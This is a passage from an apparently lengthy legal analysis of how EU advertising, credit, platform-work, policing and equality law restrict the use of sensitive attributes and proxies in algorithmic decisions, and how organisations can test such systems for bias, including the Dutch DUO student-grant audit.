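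Consent does not lift the ban. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) state that the ban applies even where the platform has a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and an exception under Article 9. Even if a user has agreed to let a platform process data on their religion, the platform may not show them adverts chosen on that basis.

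The duty falls on the platform, so an employer that asks it to show a vacancy only to Christians would be asking it to break the law. The employer could also face a discrimination claim. The ban does not cover sex and age because they are not sensitive data, but equality law still applies to job adverts targeted by either. The DSA also bars platforms from showing adverts based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors.

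Because Article 26(3) concerns the presentation of adverts, a platform can argue that it may use sensitive data to measure whether a vacancy reached fewer members of a minority, although it would still need an exception under the GDPR. If the platform then used data on users' ethnic origin to show the advert to more members of that minority, it would breach the ban, however good its reasons. An experiment that showed adverts to groups selected by ethnic origin would also breach it.

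The rules for political advertising are stricter. Under Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2024/900, which has applied since 10 October 2025, those who use personal data to target online political adverts must have collected the data from the person concerned and obtained that person's explicit and separate consent to its use for political advertising. Even then, they may not use profiling based on sensitive data. The article exempts certain messages that a party or non-profit body sends to its own members or subscribers without further targeting. It does not mention bias testing. As with the DSA, the ban covers choosing recipients by a sensitive attribute but does not seem to cover measuring afterwards who saw an advert.

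### Consumer credit

Article 18(3) of the new Consumer Credit Directive similarly bans lenders from using any special category of data to assess creditworthiness (Council of the European Union, 2023). Lenders must use relevant financial information, such as income and debts, and may not use social networks as an external source. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages.

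The ban has no exception for customers who consent. Lenders also have to be careful with ordinary bank statements, because a payment to a trade union or a clinic may reveal sensitive data. This ban again leaves out sex and age, though the directive's general non-discrimination rule covers them.

Under the directive, insurers also may not use a past cancer diagnosis for a policy linked to a loan once a period set by national law has passed. That period can be no longer than 15 years from the end of treatment.

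Two provisions affect how a lender can test its scoring for ethnic bias. Article 18(3) governs the information used to assess a consumer, so it arguably does not cover a separate test on past loans. Article 19(5) forbids lenders to process any sensitive data found in the databases used for checking creditworthiness, and does not specify a purpose. On its wording, the lender could not take ethnic data from a credit register even for a test, and would have to find it elsewhere.

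Governments had until 20 November 2025 to adopt national laws implementing CCD II, a year before they had to apply them (Regulation Tomorrow, *Published in OJ CCD II*, 2023). A lender needs to check whether its Member State has adopted them.

### Platform work

The broadest ban on inference protects people who work through digital labour platforms, such as delivery or taxi apps. Article 7 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) forbids platforms to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to infer someone's:

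- racial or ethnic origin, or migration status
- political opinions, or religious or philosophical beliefs
- disability or state of health
- emotional or psychological state
- trade union membership
- sex life or sexual orientation

Unlike the AI Act's biometric ban, this one covers inferences from any personal data, including a name or a pattern of working hours. It applies from the start of recruitment and protects self-employed workers as well as employees. The employer in the running case is not a labour platform, so the ban would not bind it, but a vendor selling the same software to a delivery app would have to take it into account.

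A complete ban on testing is hard to defend because Article 10 of the directive requires platforms to evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, including, where applicable, the effects on equal treatment at work. If they find a high risk of discrimination, they must take the necessary steps, which may mean changing or abandoning the system.

A platform could ask workers to state their ethnic origin voluntarily, because Article 7(1)(e) forbids inferring it but not asking for it. The platform would still need a GDPR exception. Estimating ethnic origin from names is riskier. The platform could argue that the ban does not cover a separate audit tool, which neither monitors workers nor makes decisions about them. But Article 7(3) extends the ban to systems that support decisions affecting workers "in any manner", and an audit may lead to changes in how the platform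 allocates work. Article 4a of the AI Act does not clearly help, because it provides an exception to the GDPR's ban and does not mention this directive.

Governments had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, and several seemed likely to be late. Germany was still drafting its law in May (DLA Piper, *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)*, 2026). In August, Szabová described progress across the EU as slow and expected the main Czech provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027 (*Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, 2026). Where the national law is late, a worker generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private platform, but the GDPR and equality law still apply.

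### Policing and air passengers

Article 11(3) of Directive (EU) 2016/680, the data protection law for police forces, prohibits profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of sensitive data. Unlike most of the other bans, this one depends on the outcome, so testing a system is a natural way to find out whether it complies. The police would still have to show that using sensitive data in the test was strictly necessary and had a legal basis.

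Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act also forbids using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban names no protected attribute, and it does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

Under Directive (EU) 2016/681, airlines send passengers' booking data to national passenger information units, which check it against police databases and against preset criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. Those criteria may never be based on a passenger's race or ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation.

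A human rights organisation challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive. In Ligue des droits humains (C-817/19, 2022), the Court of Justice upheld the directive but read it narrowly. It held that even neutrally worded criteria must not put people with protected characteristics at a particular disadvantage. It also ruled out self-learning AI that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review. The Court was concerned that nobody might be able to explain why such a system had flagged a passenger, which would make it hard for the passenger to challenge the result.

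Checking for that disadvantage is difficult because the directive also requires the units to delete immediately any passenger data that reveal ethnic origin or the other listed characteristics. The directive does not say whether a unit could test its criteria on data from another source, such as a voluntary survey of travellers.

### The bans compared

| Ban | Who is bound | Attributes named | Main exceptions or limits | Applies from | Does it block bias testing? |
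|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric categorisation: AI Act, Article 5(1)(g) | Providers and deployers | Race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life, sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets; categorising biometric data in law enforcement | 2 February 2025 | No for labelling datasets; unclear for photos of actual applicants |
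| Exploiting vulnerability: AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Providers and deployers | Age, disability, social or economic situation | Requires distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm | 2 February 2025 | No |
| Social scoring: AI Act, Article 5(1)(c) | Providers and deployers | None by name | Requires unrelated, unjustified or disproportionate bad treatment | 2 February 2025 | No, if the test has no consequences for individuals |
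| Automated decisions: GDPR, Article 22(4) | Controllers | Sensitive data | Explicit consent, or a law in the substantial public interest, with safeguards | 25 May 2018 | No; unclear for sensitive data used in training |
| Online adverts: DSA, Article 26(3) | Online platforms | Sensitive data | Most small platforms | 17 February 2024 | Probably not for measuring; yes for experiments that target adverts by sensitive data |
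| Political adverts: Regulation 2024/900, Article 18 | Controllers that target online political adverts | Sensitive data | Certain messages to members and subscribers | 10 October 2025 | Not addressed; probably the same as for the DSA |
| Consumer credit: Directive 2023/2225, Articles 18(3) and 19(5) | Lenders; credit intermediaries under Article 19(5) | Sensitive data | Mortgages and most loans above €100,000 | 20 November 2026, through national law | Yes for sensitive data in credit databases; otherwise unclear |
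| Platform work: Directive 2024/2831, Article 7(1)(e) | Digital labour platforms | Ethnic origin, disability, health, religion, sexual orientation and others, but not sex or age | None for inferring these attributes | Due 2 December 2026, through national law | Unclear for inferred data; no for data that workers volunteer |
| Police profiling: Directive 2016/680, Article 11(3) | Police and other criminal justice authorities | Sensitive data | Applies only if discrimination results | 6 May 2018, through national law | No |
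| Air passenger criteria: Directive 2016/681, Article 6(4) | Passenger information units | Ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation | None | 25 May 2018, through national law | Yes for passenger data revealing these attributes; unclear for other data |

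## Deciding whether an attribute or a proxy for it may affect a decision

If no outright ban applies, equality law determines whether an attribute may influence the ranking. Whether the discrimination is direct or indirect often decides the case, because an employer with a good enough reason can justify indirect discrimination but can almost never justify direct discrimination.

### Using the attribute as an input

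Suppose the software takes each applicant's sex as an input and adds two points for men, because men in the training data stayed longer in their jobs. A woman who matches a man on everything else ranks below him because she is a woman. This is direct discrimination, and the employer cannot defend it by proving that the men did stay longer.

The directives' definition of indirect discrimination allows for objective justification, but their definition of direct discrimination does not. Sex does not have to be the main reason for a low rank for the ranking to be direct discrimination. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, partly from British cases on rules derived from EU law, that a significant influence is enough. A difference of two points out of a hundred in a candidate's score could be significant if it decides who gets an interview.

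One of the few, specific exceptions covers genuine occupational requirements. Member States may allow an employer to require a characteristic related to a protected attribute if the nature of the job makes it a genuine and determining requirement, the aim is legitimate and the requirement is proportionate. For example, a film company may look for a woman to play a female role. *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023) describes this as a high bar, and customers' preferences do not meet it. In Bougnaoui (C-188/15, 2017), a French IT company dismissed an engineer after a client objected to her headscarf, and the Court of Justice held that the client's wishes were not an occupational requirement. Software that ranks applicants by predicting which ones clients will like could reproduce the same prejudice. Churches and other organisations with a religious ethos have somewhat more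 freedom to require a particular faith.

The law allows more differences of treatment based on age. Article 6 of Directive 2000/78 lets Member States permit them if they are objectively and reasonably justified by a legitimate aim, such as employment policy or vocational training. One example is a maximum recruitment age that leaves a reasonable period of work before retirement. But in Age Concern England (C-388/07, 2009), the Court distinguished such social policy aims from an employer's own reasons, such as cutting costs or becoming more competitive. An employer would find it very hard to defend a ranking that deducts a point for every year over 50 because older hires cost more.

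An employer may even have to treat a disabled person differently, because Article 5 of Directive 2000/78 requires reasonable accommodation. If a timed online test affects how applicants are ranked, the employer may have to give an applicant with dyslexia more time.

The exceptions differ again for goods and services. Directive 2004/113 allows providers to restrict a service to one sex only if this is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim, as with a refuge for women who have suffered violence. Directive 2000/43 has no similar exception for ethnic origin, so a landlord could not use ethnic origin to score tenants. EU law on consumer credit covers more grounds, including age, but lets lenders offer different conditions where objective criteria justify them.

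### Test-Achats and the insurers' statistics

Article 5(1) of Directive 2004/113 required equal premiums and benefits for men and women in new insurance contracts, but Article 5(2) once let Member States depart from that rule. Women live longer than men on average, so a pension for life costs an insurer more if the customer is a woman, while cover against early death costs it less. According to JURIST's *Europe court rules insurance companies may not set rates based on gender* (2011), any differences in premiums and benefits had to be proportionate, and sex had to be a determining factor in assessing risk, based on relevant and accurate actuarial and statistical data.

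Belgium used this option for life insurance. The consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law in the country's Constitutional Court, which asked the Court of Justice whether Article 5(2) was valid.

*Opinion of Advocate General Kokott* (2010) advised against allowing insurers to use sex as a risk factor. Kokott pointed out that life expectancy also depends on factors such as work, diet, smoking and exercise. Insurers used sex as a proxy for these because it was easy to record, so a man with healthy habits paid a premium that reflected the habits of other men.

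The Court reached the same result on narrower grounds in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (C-236/09, 2011), usually called Test-Achats. The directive's aim was unisex premiums and benefits, so it was based on the assumption that men and women were in comparable situations when they bought insurance. An exemption with no time limit worked against that aim and was incompatible with the Charter's provisions on sex equality. The Court declared the exemption, Article 5(2), invalid from 21 December 2012, which gave insurers time to change their prices.

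Because the Court did not find fault with the statistics, its ruling excludes the defence that sex improves the prediction. A company that sells insurance or any other service covered by the directive may not charge a woman more because its model predicts higher costs for women. Employers cannot use this defence in hiring either, because the rules on access to jobs never contained an exemption for accurate statistics.

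The judgment concerned only sex, and the Court relied on the purpose of one particular directive. It does not stop insurers from pricing by age, because EU equality directives do not cover age in goods and services. It also left open what insurers could do with features that correlate with sex. According to CCMalta's *Insurance premiums unisex pricing rules*, the European Commission then issued guidelines accepting that a car insurer could still charge more for a powerful engine, even if more men drive such cars, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right. The Commission also accepted that insurers could keep collecting data on sex for purposes such as calculating their reserves, provided individual customers' prices did not differ by sex.

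### How software recovers an attribute that the developer removed

The obvious response is to delete the sex column. Weerts and colleagues show how little this may achieve with the Adult dataset, a standard test set for machine learning that holds records on 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. Another column, "relationship", describes each person's position in the household:

| Relationship | Female | Male |
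|---|---|---|
| Husband | 1 | 19,715 |
| Wife | 2,328 | 3 |
| Unmarried | 3,928 | 1,197 |
| Own child | 3,376 | 4,205 |
| Other relative | 689 | 817 |
| Not in family | 5,870 | 6,713 |

Reading "husband" as male and "wife" as female recovers the sex of 22,047 people, or 45% of the dataset, with only four mistakes. A summary statistic could easily miss this. The association between relationship and sex is only 0.271 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (interchangeable), because the other relationship categories include both men and women. A developer therefore has to check individual categories as well as the overall score.

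Features can also reveal an attribute only in combination. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a boys' school that later admitted girls. In this invented version, 360 people apply to the employer, and some of them went to a school called Hillside, which became mixed in time for girls to leave from 2000 onwards:

| School and leaving year | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Hillside, before 2000 | 0 | 40 |
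| Hillside, 2000 or later | 60 | 20 |
| Other schools, before 2000 | 80 | 40 |
| Other schools, 2000 or later | 40 | 80 |

Half of the Hillside applicants are women, and so are half of those who left school before 2000, so neither feature alone indicates an applicant's sex. Together, however, they identify 40 applicants as men with certainty. If the employer mostly hired men in the past, the software may learn to give people who left Hillside before 2000 extra points that no woman can earn.

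A feature can reveal an attribute even if the software does not use it that way. Weerts and colleagues call the ability to reveal the attribute "proxy capacity" and the actual influence on the result "proxy use". For example, facial images nearly always contain enough information to predict skin colour, but a system that processes them may not treat people differently because of their skin colour.

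To check whether a system uses a feature, the vendor can change that feature alone and see whether the score changes. For example, it could delete "women's" from "captain of the women's chess team" and run the CV again. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool that penalised that word, according to *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment*. The check is harder when the proxy consists of many small clues, such as those in writing style, because nobody can easily produce two CVs that differ only in how male or female they sound.

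### When the law treats a proxy as the attribute itself

Some criteria are so closely tied to an attribute that using them is direct discrimination, even though the attribute is not in the rule. The leading case is Dekker (C-177/88, 1990). A Dutch youth training centre's selection committee considered Elisabeth Dekker the most suitable candidate for a job as an instructor, but the centre refused to hire her after she told the committee that she was three months pregnant. It refused because its insurer would not cover her sick pay during maternity leave and it could not afford a replacement. The Court held that only women can be refused a job because of pregnancy, so the refusal was direct sex discrimination. The cost to the centre did not justify it, and it made no difference that no man had applied.

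In Hay (C-267/12, 2013), a French bank gave employees special leave and a bonus when they married. Frédéric Hay entered a civil partnership with another man and received neither. Same-sex couples could not yet marry in France, but civil partnerships were open to all couples, so the rule also excluded many heterosexual people. The Court still found direct discrimination based on sexual orientation, because a gay employee could not qualify for the benefits by marrying a same-sex partner.

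The Court has drawn the line case by case:

| Case | Criterion | Attribute | The Court's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maruko (C-267/06, 2008) | Survivor's pension for spouses only, when same-sex couples could not marry | Sexual orientation | Direct, if surviving spouses and life partners were in comparable situations |
| Bedi (C-312/17, 2018) | Allowance that stopped when a worker qualified for an early pension | Disability | Not direct, because people without disabilities could also qualify for an early pension |
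| Szpital Kliniczny (C-16/19, 2021) | Allowance only for staff who submitted a disability certificate after a chosen date | Disability | Possibly direct, because staff who had submitted one earlier could not qualify |
| WABE (C-804/18, 2021) | Ban on all visible political, philosophical and religious signs | Religion or belief | Not direct, if the employer applied it to everyone alike |
| Müller (C-341/19, 2021) | Ban on large, conspicuous signs only | Religion or belief | Possibly direct, because some religions require a head covering |

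These rulings do not set a percentage threshold. British courts have asked whether everyone disadvantaged by the criterion has the attribute, but Hay would fail that test, and so would Müller, since someone might wear a large political badge. Weerts and colleagues propose asking whether the person would have met the criterion but for the attribute. Under this test, even a strong statistical correlation is not enough. Parviainen (2024), in *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment*, would look at what share of the disadvantaged people have the attribute and what share of the protected group the criterion completely excludes. The closer either share is to 100%, the more likely a court is to find direct discrimination.

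Both approaches would probably catch the Hillside points, since women could not attend the school at the time. Parviainen applies her approach to a real CV-screening tool. An audit found that the tool's two best predictors of job performance were the name Jared and having played lacrosse at high school. Points for being called Jared shut out practically every woman. They also shut out most men, but this is a weak defence because so many heterosexual employees missed out in Hay. Some women play lacrosse and most men do not, so Parviainen thinks a court would more likely treat points for lacrosse as indirect discrimination.

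The exact words that CV-screening software penalises can affect whether discrimination is direct or indirect. Software that marks down "maternity leave" penalises something closely bound to sex. If it marks down every CV containing "maternity", it also penalises a man who worked on a maternity ward and misses most mothers, whose CVs don't include the word. The employer may know that women are losing points but be unable to say with confidence whether the discrimination is direct or indirect.

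### When someone chooses a criterion because of ethnic origin

A criterion without an inseparable link to a protected attribute can still discriminate directly if the attribute is the reason for choosing it. This was the main issue in CHEZ, where a Bulgarian electricity company hung meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district. The link between district and ethnicity was not inseparable, since not everyone living there was Roma. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering and illegal connections.

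According to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*, the Court of Justice held that the practice was direct discrimination if ethnic origin determined the decision to impose it. The Court left that question to the Bulgarian court but pointed to relevant evidence. The company used the practice only in districts known to be mainly Roma. It had suggested to the Bulgarian equality body that Roma people were responsible for most of the tampering, and when asked for proof it replied that the problem was common knowledge. It had also treated every resident of those districts as a suspect for many years, including those who had never tampered with a meter.

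Suppose a manager asks the vendor to mark down applicants with a particular housing estate's postcode because "those people" never stay, meaning the estate's Roma residents. Marking them down would probably be direct discrimination, even though the software uses only a postcode. If the vendor used the same postcode to estimate travel time, the lower scores would more likely be indirect discrimination. An email explaining why someone added a feature may therefore be as important as the code. EU Law Analysis' *When all people in district are victims* (2015) notes that courts can order disclosure of documents to find out whether race was a factor.

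The employer could not defend itself by arguing that a low score is only advice to its recruiters. In the Danish housing case, the Court of Justice of the EU accepted that a higher risk of losing one's home could be less favourable treatment even before anyone lost it. A lower chance of a recruiter reading one's application is a similar harm. In CHEZ, the Court also rejected a Bulgarian rule that recognised discrimination only where someone had suffered harm to a right or legitimate interest. A rejected applicant therefore need not show a right to an interview.

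### Whether software that learned from past hiring discriminates directly

None of these cases concerned software that had selected its own criteria. Most scholars have assumed that such software usually discriminates indirectly, because it applies the same formula to everyone and the harm appears in the results. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue that a narrow focus on indirect discrimination is both legally flawed and undesirable, since it lets organisations try to justify treatment that the law would otherwise forbid outright.

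The less controversial part of their argument is that software can use an inseparable proxy just as a person can. An employer that deducted five points by hand from everyone who had attended a girls' school would discriminate directly, and it makes no sense to treat the employer differently because software does the subtraction.

The other part concerns bias in the data. If a recruiter unconsciously prefers men and so rejects a woman, she has suffered direct discrimination. Software trained on the recruiter's decisions may learn to prefer whatever the successful men had in common, such as a sport or a way of writing. Kelly-Lyth argues that this is the same bias, automated, and that the law should treat it the same way. The directives do not require anyone to identify a culpable individual, which answers the objection that software has no mind and so cannot have a discriminatory reason.

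The competing view is easiest to test on the running case. Suppose the employer's recruiters favoured men for ten years, the vendor trained the software on their choices using data with no column for sex, and the software learned to take points off CVs that mention a women's college and add points for lacrosse.

The deduction for a women's college is probably direct discrimination on either view, because almost everyone it affects is a woman and the college's connection with sex is not coincidental. The two sides would disagree about the lacrosse points. A supporter of the majority view would say that a woman who plays lacrosse gets the same points as a man, so the problem is that fewer women play it. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth would ask why the software values lacrosse at all. If it does so only because biased recruiters kept choosing men, sex explains the criterion, much as ethnic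 origin may have explained the height of the meters.

The second answer is persuasive if an auditor can show that the recruiters rejected women who were as well qualified as the men they hired. It is much weaker if the only evidence is that most past employees were men, since this could have other causes, such as a shortage of female applicants. If lacrosse players had also done better on a measure that the recruiters did not influence, the employer could argue that the software had found a real link between playing lacrosse and ability. But Kelly-Lyth points out that even such a measure may be misleading. If clients prefer to buy from men, sales figures may reflect the clients' prejudice rather than the seller's ability.

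Parviainen is sympathetic to the wider use of direct discrimination but sees a serious difficulty with it. Nearly all real-world data reflect some past inequality. If that were enough to raise a presumption of direct discrimination, employers would face that presumption whenever software scored a protected group lower, and they might have no practical way to clean the data. The Court's test in CHEZ, that ethnic origin "determined" the decision, seems to require more than a general influence somewhere in the data.

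Opaque systems present the opposite problem, because a court cannot find an inseparable link between sex and a proxy that nobody can identify. Parviainen imagines a video-interview tool that relies on a combination of eye movement, background noise, browser version and completion time. The vendor of the least understandable product might therefore be the most likely to get the chance to justify it.

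Software can also fail a group without preferring anyone. Kelly-Lyth's example is facial recognition trained mainly on photographs of white men, which then works badly for black women. She finds it artificial to deny that these women are at a disadvantage because of race and sex, but accepts that current interpretations of direct discrimination may not cover such cases. Capellà Ricart (2024), in *Discriminación algorítmica*, goes further and argues that the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination does not suit algorithms. Courts still have to apply the distinction, because it determines whether the employer may offer a justification.

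Until the Court settles the matter, the employer should remove any feature that works only for or against one group. It should also avoid training the software on decisions it knows were biased, even if it thinks it could justify the result as indirect discrimination. Using the attribute to repair a model raises separate questions.

### Justifying a neutral rule

Suppose the software takes ten points off applicants who would travel more than 45 minutes to work. The vendor found that 80% of earlier hires with shorter journeys stayed for at least a year, compared with 74% of those with longer ones. Because of where people live in the city, the deduction affects 40% of applicants from ethnic minorities and 15% of everyone else. Nobody chose the deduction because of ethnic origin, and people of every origin can live far away, so it may be indirect discrimination.

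The applicant must first identify an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice. The ten-point deduction is one, and Kelly-Lyth argues that the use of the whole algorithm can be another, so an applicant may be able to challenge the ranking without knowing about the deduction. The applicant must then show that the practice puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. In CHEZ the Court held that the disadvantage need not be especially serious or obvious. The figures of 40% and 15% would probably be enough, although how large the gap must be depends on statistics as well as law.

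The employer now has to justify the deduction. It needs a legitimate aim, and keeping staff for longer is one. Kelly-Lyth writes that saving money is unlikely to be enough by itself, and suggests that a court could reject "culture fit" as an aim if it only means hiring people who resemble the existing staff.

The deduction must also be suitable, meaning it must help to achieve the aim. The vendor's figures show a difference of six percentage points, so it may help a little. But an employer must also pursue its aim consistently. In the Danish housing case, the Court told the national court to ask why the redevelopment duty did not apply to neighbourhoods with the same social problems but fewer residents of non-Western origin. The employer would face a similar question if it ignored long journeys when hiring managers, or if the job could be done from home.

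The deduction must also be necessary, which it isn't if a less harmful measure would work about as well. The employer could tell applicants the shift times and ask whether they can get there, or offer help with travel costs. It could also count travel time only for shifts that start before the buses do. In CHEZ, the Court noted that other companies had reportedly found different ways to stop tampering, and asked the Bulgarian court to examine whether those would have worked.

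The design of a company's own system can defeat its argument that it had no alternative. In December 2020 a court in Bologna, Italy, found that the food delivery company Deliveroo had discriminated indirectly through a ranking that penalised riders who failed to show up for booked shifts, whatever the reason, including a strike. But Deliveroo used a simulation to protect a rider's score after an accident at work or a platform failure. The case study *Counterfactual fairness* explains that the court considered ignoring other reasons for absence a deliberate choice, not a technical limitation.

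Finally, the harm must not be out of proportion to the benefit, even if no milder measure exists. Legal Island's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria (Judgment) [2015]* highlights this step, where the national court had to weigh the company's aims against the residents' interest in reading their own meters without being stigmatised. In its press summary, the European Court of Justice (2015) said the practice appeared disproportionate even if there had been tampering in the district.

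For an ordinary office job, the employer would probably fail the necessity test, because it could easily ask applicants about travel instead. It would perhaps fail on proportionality too, because a six-point difference in the share of employees who stay a year is a modest gain compared with the harm to many minority applicants, who would lose a realistic chance of an interview. The employer would have a much better case if it were hiring lift engineers who had to reach trapped passengers within half an hour, though it should then measure the journey to the lifts rather than to its office.

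### Whether accuracy alone can justify a disadvantage

The vendor may argue that using the software is justified because it predicts who will succeed better than any recruiter could. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker has made a version of this argument, which Kelly-Lyth examines. Hacker argues that predicting performance will often be a legitimate aim in itself. If the software is substantially accurate, he says, human judgment is unlikely to be an equally effective alternative, and the employer need not explain why each feature matters. Kelly-Lyth accepts that existing case law may support the point about explanation, but notes that the directives do not require courts to take that approach.

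Her main objection concerns what the software predicts. It might give high scores to applicants who speak slowly, use active verbs and play certain sports, and those applicants might then be promoted quickly. The prediction would be accurate, but if the managers who decide on promotions prefer men, the software has learned to predict the managers' preferences. An employer cannot show that a feature helps to find good workers by showing that it finds workers whom biased managers like. The travel-time rule is less open to this criticism because whether someone stays for a year depends less directly on a manager's opinion, although people also leave jobs where they are badly treated.

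Accuracy can help to show that the software is suitable, but the legal test also requires it to be necessary, which depends on a comparison with alternatives, including other versions of the same software. Suppose the software correctly predicts whether a hire will stay for a year in 71% of cases with the travel-time feature and 70% without it. The employer then has to justify the disadvantage by that one percentage point, not by the overall 71%, because the software keeps nearly all of its accuracy when the vendor removes the feature. Kelly-Lyth concludes that an employer should use a less biased system if it can reasonably obtain one that is equally accurate.

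A better defence is that the software is less biased than the people it replaced. Kelly-Lyth compares two employers whose managers rate women lower than men. One adopts software that also gives women lower scores but by a smaller margin, while the other sees the evidence of its managers' bias and changes nothing. The first could probably justify its choice if it had taken the least biased option available and the scores measured something relevant. The second might fail the necessity test because it did nothing, though a court would be unlikely to order it to buy a particular product when it could train its managers or give their ratings less weight.

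A successful justification may not last. If a vendor later releases an equally accurate version with a smaller gap, the employer will find it harder to justify using the old one.

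## Testing for bias without collecting sensitive data

The employer can test its ranking for bias on sex and age by comparing results directly, because neither is sensitive data. For ethnic origin, religion, disability and sexual orientation, it must first check whether other data would be enough. The exception for bias testing in *Art. 4a AI Act* applies only if the task "cannot be effectively fulfilled by processing other data, including synthetic or anonymised data". Both vendors and employers must meet this condition and record why other data would not have worked.

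The word "effectively" means that an alternative does not rule out the exception if it would miss the bias the employer suspects. The article does not expressly require anyone to try every alternative first, but the employer cannot write a convincing explanation without knowing what each one can detect. Berendsen and Beauxis-Aussalet argue in *Fairness versus Privacy* that the alternatives reduce but do not eliminate the need for sensitive data, and that researchers have studied them too little.

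### When data stop being personal

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, but deleting names is rarely enough to make data anonymous. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) set out how to tell whether data is anonymous. The EDPB invited comments on the draft until 30 October 2026.

Under the draft, data are anonymous if they do not relate to a person, or if the people who may get hold of them have no reasonably likely means of identifying the person they relate to. The risk of identification must be insignificant, but it does not have to be zero. Whether data are anonymous can depend on who holds them, as the Court of Justice accepted in EDPS v SRB (C-413/23 P). For example, a list of coded applications may be personal data for the employer, which has the key, and anonymous for an independent university that has no way of identifying the applicants. A contractor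 that analyses the list on the employer's behalf must treat it as personal data, because the employer can identify the applicants.

The draft offers three tests:

- **No record isolation:** the data contain no unique combination of values that belongs to one person.
- **No linkage:** nobody can match a record with other information about the same person.
- **No inference:** nobody can use the data to work out something specific and meaningful about a particular person.

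Data that pass all three are anonymous. Data that fail one need a closer look, but may still turn out to be anonymous.

The employer's 10,000 applications would fail the first test even without names, because hardly any two applicants share the same schools, jobs and dates. Group totals are usually safer. But if nine Roma people applied and none got an interview, the total reveals each person's result to anyone who knows they applied.

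Anonymising data is also a form of processing. According to the EDPB, it needs a legal basis, and an exception under Article 9 if the original data are sensitive. The employer therefore needs an exception to collect applicants' ethnic origin, even if it anonymises the data immediately.

### Statistics about areas

Many public bodies publish data on the ethnic make-up or migration background of each district's residents. An employer could use these data to compare interview rates for applicants from districts with large and small minority populations, without knowing any individual applicant's origin.

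Suppose 1,000 people apply from Northgate, where 40% of residents belong to an ethnic minority, and 100 of the applicants (10%) get an interview. In Southgate, where 10% of residents belong to a minority, 16% of applicants get one. These figures could mean that minority applicants do worse, but they do not establish it. If 400 of the Northgate applicants belong to a minority, they might have received all 100 interviews, a rate of 25%, or none of them.

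Drawing a straight line through the two districts doesn't solve the problem. The interview rate falls by six percentage points as the minority share rises by 30, so the line implies a rate of 18% where nobody belongs to a minority and minus 2% where everybody does. Since no group can have a negative interview rate, something else about Northgate, such as a long journey to work, must be lowering its applicants' scores.

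The example also assumes that applicants resemble their neighbours, which may be wrong. Van Bekkum notes that public postcode statistics would probably not have been representative for the Dutch student grants agency, because they describe the general population and not students with grants.

Area statistics are therefore an easy first check. They can give the employer a reason to examine how the software uses postcodes and travel times, but the employer cannot use them to calculate the interview rate of any ethnic group. The employer should keep the comparison at district level, because using a district to estimate an applicant's ethnic origin creates sensitive data.

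### Group totals from a statistics office

A national statistics office may already have records of people's origin that an employer lacks. If the law allows, the employer sends the office a list of applicants and their results. The office matches the list with its records and returns a table showing how many people in each group applied and how many got an interview, so the employer never learns anyone's origin.

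This is the only alternative that can measure the actual gap between groups of real applicants without the employer holding sensitive data about them. Van Bekkum thought the AI Act's original exception, which had the same safeguards as Article 4a, could allow a vendor to receive anonymised data that a statistics office had lawfully collected.

The method works only if the office has the legal power and the time to help, and a private employer can't count on either. Population registers often record country of birth, which does not establish ethnic origin on its own, and they rarely record religion or sexual orientation. Offices also suppress figures for small groups to protect privacy, so the employer might get a figure for minority applicants as a whole but none for minority women over 50. The employer also needs a new table each time the vendor changes the software.

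How the law applies also depends on who does the matching. A statistics office that acts under its own statute is responsible for its own processing. A private firm that matched the records on the employer's instructions would be a processor, and the employer would still need an exception for the sensitive data.

### How auditors tested the Dutch student grants system

The best-documented example of testing with group totals is the audit of DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested the agency's risk profiling algorithm with and without data on migration background.

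DUO's system is the real-life basis for van Bekkum's example of an agency looking for students who register a false address to get a larger grant. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a simple formula to score each student from 0 to 180, based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents scored higher. Anyone with 60 points or more counted as high risk, and staff used the risk categories to help choose whom to investigate. DUO scored more than 350,000 students this way. The formula involved no machine learning, and the bias went unnoticed for over ten years.

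After concerns about bias arose, DUO asked Statistics Netherlands for figures on students' origins. The office supplied totals for each combination of education, age and distance, rounded to the nearest ten, and published nothing on groups of fewer than ten people. It counted students as having a non-European migration background if they or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

The totals showed that vocational students, and students living within 10 kilometres of their parents, were more likely than average to have a non-European background. The formula gave younger students more points, but students aged 23 or over were more likely to have a non-European background, so age alone might seem to have favoured that group. Testing each characteristic separately would have missed that the group was strongly overrepresented among students aged 15 to 18 who lived within a kilometre of their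 parents.

Group totals worked unusually well here because the formula had few inputs. Four types of education, five age bands and eight known distance bands make 160 combinations, and the office could count the students in each. Software that reads whole CVs would produce almost as many combinations as applicants, so the employer would have to ask for totals by result instead, such as the number of people from each group who reached the top 500.

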